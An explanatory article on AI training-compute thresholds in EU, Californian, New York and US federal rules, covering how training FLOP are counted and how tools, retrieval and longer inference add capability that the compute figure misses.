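# Training-compute thresholds and the capability that tools and retrieval add after training

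## How training compute is counted and how tools add capability afterwards

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model, before anyone uses it. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have written rules that set a compute threshold, a specific number of FLOP. Developers whose models exceed it have extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting the results.

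The training-compute figure describes how the developer made the model. People can then connect the finished model to other software, such as a document store, a search engine or an interpreter that runs programs. This lets the model do things it could not do alone, but its training compute does not change. How badly this undermines a threshold depends on how much capability the software adds and whether anyone can find that out before release.

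### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large formula for predicting text. The adjustable numbers in the formula are called parameters, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. To train the model, a developer splits a large amount of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. When training ends, the parameters stop changing.

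The cost of this is easy to estimate. To make a prediction, the model multiplies and adds roughly once per parameter for each token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out the nudges takes a second pass through the formula, backwards, at about twice the price: 4 FLOP more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) arrives in this way at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so that

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

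GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times 175 billion times 300 billion is 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives 3.14 × 10^23 because it uses the unrounded 174.6 billion parameters. It leaves out attention, the operation that relates the input tokens to one another, because attention typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total. Regulators use the same calculation. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example from the European Commission's guidelines, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

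The formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to compute. In the list of open models in *UberWeb* (2026), Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's, but its 36 trillion training tokens bring its total to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times GPT-3's. "Mixture of experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters.

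Often a developer publishes neither number. An outsider can then estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they ran, the chip's top speed and the fraction of that speed achieved in training. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, does this for OpenAI's image model ImageGPT. About 2,500 chip-days at 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed 30% utilisation come to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI allows a factor of three either way for its best-documented estimates and a factor of 31 for its most speculative, which include GPT-4. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether a model near a threshold has crossed it, while the developer can check its logs. The European Commission (2025) accepts both the "hardware-based" and the "architecture-based" method in an annex to its guidelines.

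### What falls inside the count

Pre-training is the first long run on general text, and it gives the model most of its knowledge. Post-training is everything the developer does to the parameters afterwards, including teaching the model to follow instructions, reason at length, refuse some requests and use tools. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question.

There is no agreed rule for what counts as "training compute". According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The difference used to be small. Epoch AI, in an essay with writers from Google DeepMind, estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99% of the total when the EU drafted its law, and says that post-training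 has grown much faster since.

The same arithmetic applies to post-training, with one correction. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task and training makes the ones that score well more likely, so the count must also include the compute used to generate the attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter per token for the forward pass that generates each attempt, 2 for running a reference model over it, and the usual 6 for training, for a total of 10.

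Inference needs only the forward pass. GPT-3 uses about 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP to write a thousand-token answer, roughly a billionth of the compute used to train it. Across hundreds of millions of users, total inference compute can exceed training compute, but the training figure excludes it.

### A tool call, step by step

On its own, a language model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot check a thermometer or open a file. What it can do is write something that another program treats as an instruction, and tool use consists of little more than that. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, takes the example of a user who asks about the weather in Paris:

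1. The application sends the model the question, together with a description of a tool that returns the weather for a given location.
2. The model writes a request for that tool, with "Paris" as the location.
3. The application, which is ordinary software, picks up the request and queries a weather service.
4. The application sends the model the whole exchange so far plus the result, 25 degrees.
5. The model writes an answer containing the 25 degrees, or else another request, and then the cycle repeats.

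"The model never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works* by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The parameters are the same at step 5 as at step 1, and only the input has grown. But a longer input can change the model's output a great deal. Brown and colleagues ran GPT-3 on all their tests without adjusting any parameters. They put the instructions, and often some solved examples, in the text before the question. A tool result is also added to the model's input.

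The software that runs this cycle is the scaffold. It executes the requests, stores notes and selects what goes into the model's input next. The model, tools, scaffold and user interface together make up the system that people use, but training compute is a property of the model alone. EU law deliberately separates models from systems. A recital in the AI Act, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in its consultation on the guidelines, calls for general-purpose models to be "set apart from the notion of AI systems".

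### Retrieval, web search and code execution

Retrieval can do without any request from the model. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of a hundred words. A small encoder model turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places it near passages on similar matters. When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the software picks the handful of passages that lie closest. It joins each passage to the question, and a generator with 400 million parameters estimates how likely any given answer is. The system then weights these estimates by how well each passage matched:

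p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage),

with the sum running over the retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues call the generator's parameters its parametric memory and the passage index its non-parametric memory. They showed that swapping the index for one of a different date updates the system's knowledge with no retraining. The price lies elsewhere: retrieval, as *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) points out, adds storage and inference costs.

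Web search follows the tool-call cycle. The model writes a query, a search engine runs it, and the results are added to the model's input. If the results are inadequate, the model can write a better query, so one question may lead to several searches before the user sees anything. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes the whole cycle running on the company's servers. Here the store of documents is the open web, which changes daily and which no developer has vetted. Tools can also be combined. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a program filtering search results before they reach the model.

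Retrieval and search supply text that the model lacks, while code execution takes work off its hands. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, gave OpenAI's Codex model word problems such as this one: Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, so how much is left? Codex wrote a short program that multiplies five by three and subtracts the product from 23. A Python interpreter ran it, and whatever came out was the answer. (In current products the output goes back to the model, which can repair a faulty program and try again.)

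With the interpreter, Codex solved 72.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics questions. When it had to write the program and predict the output without running it, it solved 23.2%, so the gain came from running the program rather than from writing code. But 23.2% is a poor baseline for measuring what the interpreter adds, because the same model solved 65.6% by reasoning in ordinary sentences. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the interpreter runs a program faithfully even when the program is wrong for the question.

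### Three changes that look like one

When a company announces that its model now searches the web and scores higher on some test, the company may have done one or more of three things. It may have connected a search engine without changing the model, trained the model further so that it writes better queries, or let the model run for longer on each question.

| Change | Parameter count | Training compute | Inference compute |
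|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting a tool | Same | Same | Rises, as tool descriptions and results lengthen the input |
| Training the model to use it | Usually the same, with new values | Rises, often by a tiny fraction | Much the same per token |
| Letting the model run longer | Same | Same | Rises with every extra token or attempt |

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give figures for the second row by estimating the extra training for two early systems. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools using about 0.1% as much compute as its original training. WebGPT learned to use a web browser with about 0.01%. Additions of that size would barely change a model's total, even under a law that counts every FLOP of post-training.

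The *PAL* experiments include a clear example of the third row. Gao and colleagues had Codex attempt each problem forty times and took the most common answer, which raised its score from 72.0% to 80.4%. The model and interpreter stayed the same, but inference used about forty times as much compute.

In commercial models, the effects of training in tool use, the tools themselves and longer runs are hard to separate. Anthropic trains Claude on thousands of successful runs with particular tool formats, and reports that Claude uses those formats more reliably than equivalent ones written by customers. Much of the training in tool use therefore happens before a customer connects any tools, and the training figure already includes it. In Epoch AI's chart, OpenAI's o3 scores well above its unaided result when it has tools, at the same training compute. This is good evidence that the training figure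 misses some capability, but weaker evidence of how much the tools themselves add, because runs with tools also tend to be longer.

### A trigger for scrutiny

Serious testing for dangerous abilities takes experts and time, and developers release far more models than anyone could test this way. Regulators therefore need a way to choose which models to test before knowing what the tests would show. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that training compute suits this purpose because it tends to rise with general ability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and others can verify it afterwards. Large amounts of compute also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

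A large compute figure is therefore a reason to examine a model, but it does not mean the model is dangerous. The same article recommends using thresholds as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. The EU's rule works roughly this way. A model above the threshold is presumed to be high-impact, but its provider can contest that with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

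A training-compute threshold can fail in two ways. It can make the developer of a harmless model pay for an examination that clears it, or it can fail to trigger an examination of a dangerous model. The article's example of the second failure is MegaSyn, a specialised drug-discovery program. When its users reversed its goal so that it searched for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Tools can make only the second failure more likely, because they can add capability but cannot add to the compute count.

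A model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens has a training compute of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 4% below the 10^25 at which the EU's presumption begins. Connecting it to a search engine changes neither the parameters nor the training tokens, so the count stays the same. If the developer also trains the model to search, at Toolformer's rate, the count rises to 9.61 × 10^24, still under the threshold. But if the search engine helps on some dangerous task as much as five times the training compute would, the system performs on that task like a model trained with 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, far over the threshold. With the same gain, any model trained with more than about 2 × 10^24 FLOP would also perform like one over the threshold. The factor of five is hypothetical, and what a threshold misses depends on the true factor.

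## Which laws use compute thresholds and where tools enter them

A rule based only on training compute would never cover a model because of its tools. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold because of what the model can do, and its tools are part of the evidence. The California and New York laws have no such provision.

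| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Can tools bring a model into scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, if the Commission designates the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | No |
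| US framework of June 2026 | None known | Voluntary | Unclear |

### The EU's presumption

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. A provider is whoever develops a model and supplies it in the EU under its own name. Providers of all general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models in the upper tier, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft.

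Compute is only a rough guide to which models fall in the lower tier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the tier even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can qualify with less than 10^23 FLOP.

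The Act itself sets the threshold for the upper tier. Under Article 51(2), which the European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces in its current form, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects that level to change as models improve.

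A provider must estimate the model's total training compute before the main pre-training run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total for as long as the model exists.

A provider that contests the presumption bears the burden of proof. Safeguards do not help its case, because the European Commission considers that a dangerous model with good safeguards still presents systemic risk. The Commission first mentions tools here, when it strongly advises providers to include any information that bears on the model's capabilities, such as "expected tool use". A provider that wins its case must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. If it won by showing that the model would run without tools, it would presumably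 have to notify the Commission before adding them.

### What goes into the total

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, the total includes computation for activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The guidelines generalize this to all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular anything that directly updates the parameters, so reinforcement learning counts.

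The compute used to generate synthetic data also counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes compute for data the developer discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because it needed all 100 to find those 10. A developer that builds on existing parameters, for example by merging two models, must also include the compute that produced those parameters.

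The Commission leaves out several other costs:

- tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- exploratory research whose only product is what the researchers learned;
- training a separate model that scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning;
- training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from, a technique called distillation.

Because of the distillation exclusion, a small model can acquire some of a large model's skill with tools while adding little to its own compute total. A developer can have the large model carry out thousands of searches, record what it does and train the small model on the records. The small model's total includes the compute for training on the records and, if they are private, for generating them, but not the much larger amount used to train the large model.

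Suppose that a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1.2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning in which the model practises with a search tool, and 0.3 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data. The total is

(8.0 + 1.2 + 0.3) × 10^24 = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is 5% below the threshold. At release the developer also connects the model to a large store of technical documents. The total is still 9.5 × 10^24, because nobody has trained anything.

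If the developer had only described the search tool in the model's input, without having the model practice using it, the total would have been 8.3 × 10^24. The model would probably search less well, but a model already good at following instructions might lose little. The count depends on how the developer taught the skill and doesn't measure how useful the skill is.

It takes a large amount of synthetic data to affect the total much. In the example, a model with 100 billion parameters writes 1.5 trillion tokens, five times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP and adds about 3% to the trained model's total.

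The total is also approximate, because the European Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP may have used anything from 6.7 × 10^24 to 12.4 × 10^24. The permitted error of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP in either direction is more than twice the compute spent on search training in the example.

### Training and tools added after release

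The Commission continues to count training compute after a model goes on sale, although the words "prior to deployment" in the recital might suggest otherwise. It treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, and it regards everything the same provider later develops from that run as the same model. In the example, another 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP of search training a year after release would bring the total to 10.1 × 10^24, and the provider would have to notify the Commission.

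This broad definition can also delay the duties. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027. The European Commission says in its FAQ that this delay may also cover a new release built on an old pre-training run. A company could therefore retrain an old model to use tools, sell it under a new name and still have until August 2027 to comply.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model already counts as a systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company that modified it takes on the full set of duties.

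For the model in the example, a third of the original training compute is about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At Toolformer's rate of about 0.1% of the original compute, training the model to use tools would take less than 10^22 FLOP, under 1/300 of the threshold. Connecting a tool without further training can never meet the criterion. The European Commission concedes that few modifications now reach a third and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

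The one-third rule of thumb also leaves a gap for models just below the threshold. Suppose another company does the extra 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP of search training. The model's total training compute is now 10.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the second company has added only 6% to the original compute, so it is not a provider, and the original provider does not have to count training that others do on their own account. By the Commission's figures, neither company has to notify anyone. The Commission could still object, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. Its guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

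If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, and the original is not a systemic-risk model, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. In the example, this is roughly a hundredth of the real figure. Crossing the threshold normally brings only the lighter duties of the lower tier, and those apply only to the modification itself.

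### Designation below the threshold

Article 51(1)(b) is the part of the Act that can apply to a model because of its tools. It lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts.

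The Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which a law firm's page, Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, reproduces in full:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
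- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities;
- its reach among businesses, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

Under the fifth criterion, which covers capabilities, the Commission considers how many tasks the model can do without more training, how readily it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and "the tools it has access to". A small model with powerful tools would look harmless on parameter count and training compute but could look dangerous on this criterion. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, so the Commission has to decide which matters more.

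The European Commission's answers to frequently asked questions give the clearest hint of how it would decide. In its answer about AI agents, which are systems that act on their surroundings through tool calls, the Commission said that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designation. It called its thinking on agents preliminary, but tools can in principle move a model from one tier to the other without a change in total compute.

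The Act does not settle whose tools count. A provider that sells a model with a built-in search engine has plainly given it access to a tool, but anyone can download an open model and connect it to whatever they like. The phrase "the tools it has access to" could cover only the tools the provider supplies, or also any that customers might foreseeably connect. For a model that can write tool calls, the broader reading includes nearly any software. The phrase in the Commission's answer, "tool use of the model", fits both readings.

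To qualify for designation on capability, a model must be equivalent to the most advanced models, which also have search engines and code interpreters. If tools improved every model by the same proportion, a model that was less capable than the leading models without tools would still be less capable with them. The Commission could then designate it on capability only by comparing its performance with tools to the leading models' performance without them. Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify which comparison to make. A model could also qualify on impact, through its number of users, but that has little to do with tools.

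The European Commission does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify it or to comply with the safety duties unless it has designated their model. This is more lenient than a plain reading of Article 51(1)(a), which puts a model with high-impact capabilities in the upper tier whatever its compute. In practice, the Commission therefore has to find a small but dangerous model through the Scientific Panel, its own investigations or a complaint.

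The Commission can request technical documentation from most providers in the lower tier. Providers that release their models under a free, open-source licence don't have to prepare it unless the model poses a systemic risk. Outsiders can attach tools most freely to these open-source models, so the Commission is likely to have the least documentation on some of the cases where tools matter most.

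Designation takes effect when the Commission informs the provider, not when the model acquires the capability. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons. A provider that has since removed a tool might cite the removal as a new reason.

### Whether the Commission has used its powers

The EU AI Act's threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation addressed problems such as missing technical standards, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and Article 51, which sets the threshold, has no such marks.

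Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so no new law is needed. In an earlier set of answers, the Commission mentioned the possibility of changing the number or adding other thresholds. The Commission's science service (JRC, 2025) has published six reports by outside experts on how to classify models, including one on training-compute thresholds.

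The growing number of models that exceed the threshold is creating pressure to change it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. An update in response to this concern would presumably raise the threshold. More models would then fall below it, and the Commission would rely more on designation to catch any whose tools made them dangerous.

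The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, records no designation based on capability. The Scientific Panel had only recently held its first meeting, so its alerts had hardly had time to lead to one. Any later designation should be visible, because Article 52(6), reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current. For now, the tools criterion appears to be untested. The Commission has the power to designate a small model with strong tools, but no known case shows how much evidence it would require.

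Once a model enters the upper tier by either route, its provider must keep assessing its risks throughout the model's life. Tools added after release can matter a great deal to that assessment, and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, covers testing them in more detail.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold.

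The California total covers the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. Connecting a search engine takes almost no computing power, so it adds almost nothing to the total even if it counts as a material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data, so it is less clear than in Europe whether the computing power used to generate it counts.

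Developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. California has no counterpart to the EU's designation power. If tools made a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP as dangerous as a much larger one, no official could bring it under the act.

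For models already in scope, tools can affect at least two requirements. A large developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model, and its framework must explain how it decides which modifications are substantial. The developer could therefore decide whether adding a major new tool is a substantial modification.

Tools also enter through the definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software only if the model did not contribute materially. A developer therefore cannot ignore a risk just because the model would need a tool to cause the harm. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion could cover much of what a search tool returns, but it is harder to apply when the model combines scattered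 public documents into something that none of them contains.

Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions need updating and make recommendations to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell early and easily that a rule covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Training compute does well on all these criteria, but a measure of what a model can do with tools does badly because it is available only after training, is expensive to obtain and varies with the tools the tester chooses. The department may well recommend a new compute threshold, but the criteria do not favour a definition that accounts for tools.

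### New York

New York's legislature first passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from such a model for more than $5 million. The distillation rule accounted for the fact that a small model can acquire much of a large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The bill had no corresponding rule for ability that comes from tools.

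Their bill addressed tools at the testing stage. It would have required developers to describe how they tested whether a model could be combined with other software in ways that increased the risk of serious harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to replace most of its text with provisions modelled on California's. The amended act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. As in California, tools cannot bring a model into scope. The New York act is stricter in some respects. For example, it allows 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

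### The federal government

The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they used mainly biological sequence data. The Secretary of Commerce could replace these provisional thresholds. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

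The order also defined a "dual-use foundation model" by capability, as one that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks or "could be easily modified" to do so. But until the Secretary set other conditions, the reporting duty depended on the compute figures, so arguing that connecting a tool is an easy modification would not have brought more models into scope. Companies with models above the compute thresholds did have to report the results of any tests they had run on the use of "software or tools to influence real or virtual events".

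The biological threshold was an early attempt to cover specialised models, which can be dangerous even when trained with modest compute. It was a thousand times lower than the general threshold but depended on the training data, so a general language model that queried a biological database through a tool would still have been subject to the general 10^26 threshold.

The federal government has taken a different approach since June 2026, when an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that it amounts to one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw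 its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

It is hard to tell how officials choose models under this framework. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (The Information, November 2026). In the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, officials acted on particular products. If they choose models by what those products can do, they can take tools into account from the start, which neither California nor New York can. But a developer with a modest model and powerful tools has no published threshold for judging whether the government will take an interest.

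## The case for keeping training compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that training compute is a poor measure of danger. They argue that regulators have to choose a few models to examine before anyone has tested them, and that no other available number is as useful for making that choice. Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case in *Training Compute Thresholds*. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes a similar case for legal readers. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to the AI Act in a study for the European Commission's science service, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*. Lennart Heim helped write all three works, so they are not independent.

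### Why compute and not a better measure

The measures that track danger most closely are also the hardest to obtain. A direct estimate of the harm a model would cause would be ideal, but there is little history to base one on. Capability tests are next best, but nobody can run them until the model exists, small changes in a question's wording can shift the scores, and a developer might make its model do badly on purpose. The number of users is unknown before release. A developer knows its training compute early, because it has to budget for the chips before training starts.

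More compute reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually mean better performance on real tasks, and better performance usually means more potential for harm. Each of these links is loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The computer scientist Sara Hooker considers it too crude to rely on. Erben and colleagues add that the link between pre-training and capability has weakened, and that compute predicts a model's average score across many tasks much better than its score on any one task. This is a serious weakness if the regulator is worried about one task, such as designing a pathogen.

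Heim and Koessler therefore want models that cross a threshold to trigger mainly light duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. They want more burdensome safeguards to depend on the test results. Other regulators work this way. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

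A threshold also exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. This protection weakens as computation gets cheaper, with the amount a dollar buys doubling roughly every two years.

### How hard compute is to hide

A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and often a cloud company that bills for every chip-hour. Outsiders can therefore, in principle, check a developer's compute figure without seeing the model.

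Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on training-compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Some checks could begin now. Cloud companies already keep the relevant billing records, and software that monitors power and network use has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Tamper-resistant meters inside the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

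As a cheaper check, Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Tools would make the results harder to interpret, because a small model with a good search engine could look like a large model whose developer had lied about its compute. Regulators would have to compare models without their tools.

Training compute is far easier to observe than tool use. Connecting a model to a search engine takes no new chips and leaves no distinctive trace in a cloud company's bills, so a rule triggered by that connection would be much harder to enforce than one triggered by training.

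### What closer study can correct

The defenders' simplest reply to the objection about tools is that a threshold only selects models for testing, and the tests can include tools. Heim and Koessler say evaluators should add fine-tuning and other enhancements before testing a model, since people will use the enhanced version.

Better tests help identify dangerous models above the compute threshold, but not those below it. Suppose that ten models are dangerous when connected to tools, and that seven of them exceed the threshold. Even perfect tests would identify only those seven, because nobody would run them on the other three.

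Erben and colleagues answer that the threshold need not be perfect, because the Commission can also designate models below it. That is a good answer in the EU if the Commission uses this power, which it had not visibly done when enforcement began. Officials in California and New York have no such power, so the answer does not apply there.

### Whether tools preserve the ranking

Another reply is that everyone can use the same tools. If a search engine helps every model by the same factor, the models with more training compute stay ahead, and a regulator can still use training compute to find the most capable ones.

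Tools change the ranking only if they help the smaller model much more than the larger one. To overtake a model with ten times its training compute, the smaller model would need more than ten times the larger one's gain. Heim and Koessler think this is unlikely, particularly for advanced models. They expect enhancements to improve gradually without letting models "leapfrog" several generations, and they cite evidence that some enhancements work better on larger models. Whether search and code execution follow that pattern has to be tested, and the answer may differ between looking up facts and solving problems.

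The most recent evidence concerns longer runs rather than tools. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups models by training compute and compares their scores at similar output lengths. The groups with more training compute scored higher at every length. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,000 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP can also score 70%, but they needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many.

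Ruiloba Portilla also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. The larger model scored higher on every test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. But on tau2-bench, in which models handle customer-service requests by calling tools, the smaller model gained more per token, which narrowed the larger model's lead. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it suggests that the ranking can be stable overall and less stable on particular kinds of work.

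Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and for that purpose only the order matters. But if tools improve every model, the fiftieth-best model may become able to do something dangerous even if the ranking stays the same, and the threshold would miss it.

A supporter of compute thresholds could reply that the leading models would have reached that level first, giving society time to prepare. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that a given capability may become less dangerous as defences improve. This is plausible for hacking, where defenders can use the best models to find and repair flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but it is less reassuring where no good defence exists.

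### Lowering the threshold to allow for tools

If the worry is a fixed level of capability, regulators can build in a margin. Suppose that tools improve performance as much as multiplying training compute by some factor, the gain. Then

adjusted threshold = original threshold ÷ gain.

If tools and retrieval improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should fall to 10^24. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of about a factor of ten to cover future enhancements of all kinds.

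The right threshold is hard to set because the gain depends on the task. If the gain ranges from 1 to 20, the right threshold could be anywhere from 10^25 down to 5 × 10^23. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts the gains from current enhancements at 5 to 30, and a gain of 30 would lower the threshold to 3.3 × 10^23.

Using the average gain does not solve this. Suppose that tools add nothing on half of the dangerous tasks, a factor of 1, and are equivalent to 20 times the training compute on the other half. The average gain is 10.5, which gives a threshold of about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP would fall below that threshold, although on half the tasks it would perform like a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25. To catch it, a regulator has to use the gain on the task it fears most. It can learn that gain only by testing earlier models with tools, and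 it has to assume that later models will gain as much.

Lowering the threshold to account for tools also risks counting the same gain twice. Heim and Koessler say regulators should set a threshold by looking at finished products such as ChatGPT, which already include enhancements. If lawmakers chose 10^25 on that basis, it already accounts for the tools of the time, and only later improvement justifies lowering it. For example, if tools were worth a factor of 4 then and 10 now, the threshold should fall by a factor of 2.5, to 4 × 10^24.

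A lower threshold covers more models, including ones that are cheaper to train. The costs below use Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. The counts are the latest available for each level, but they are old for such a fast-moving field.

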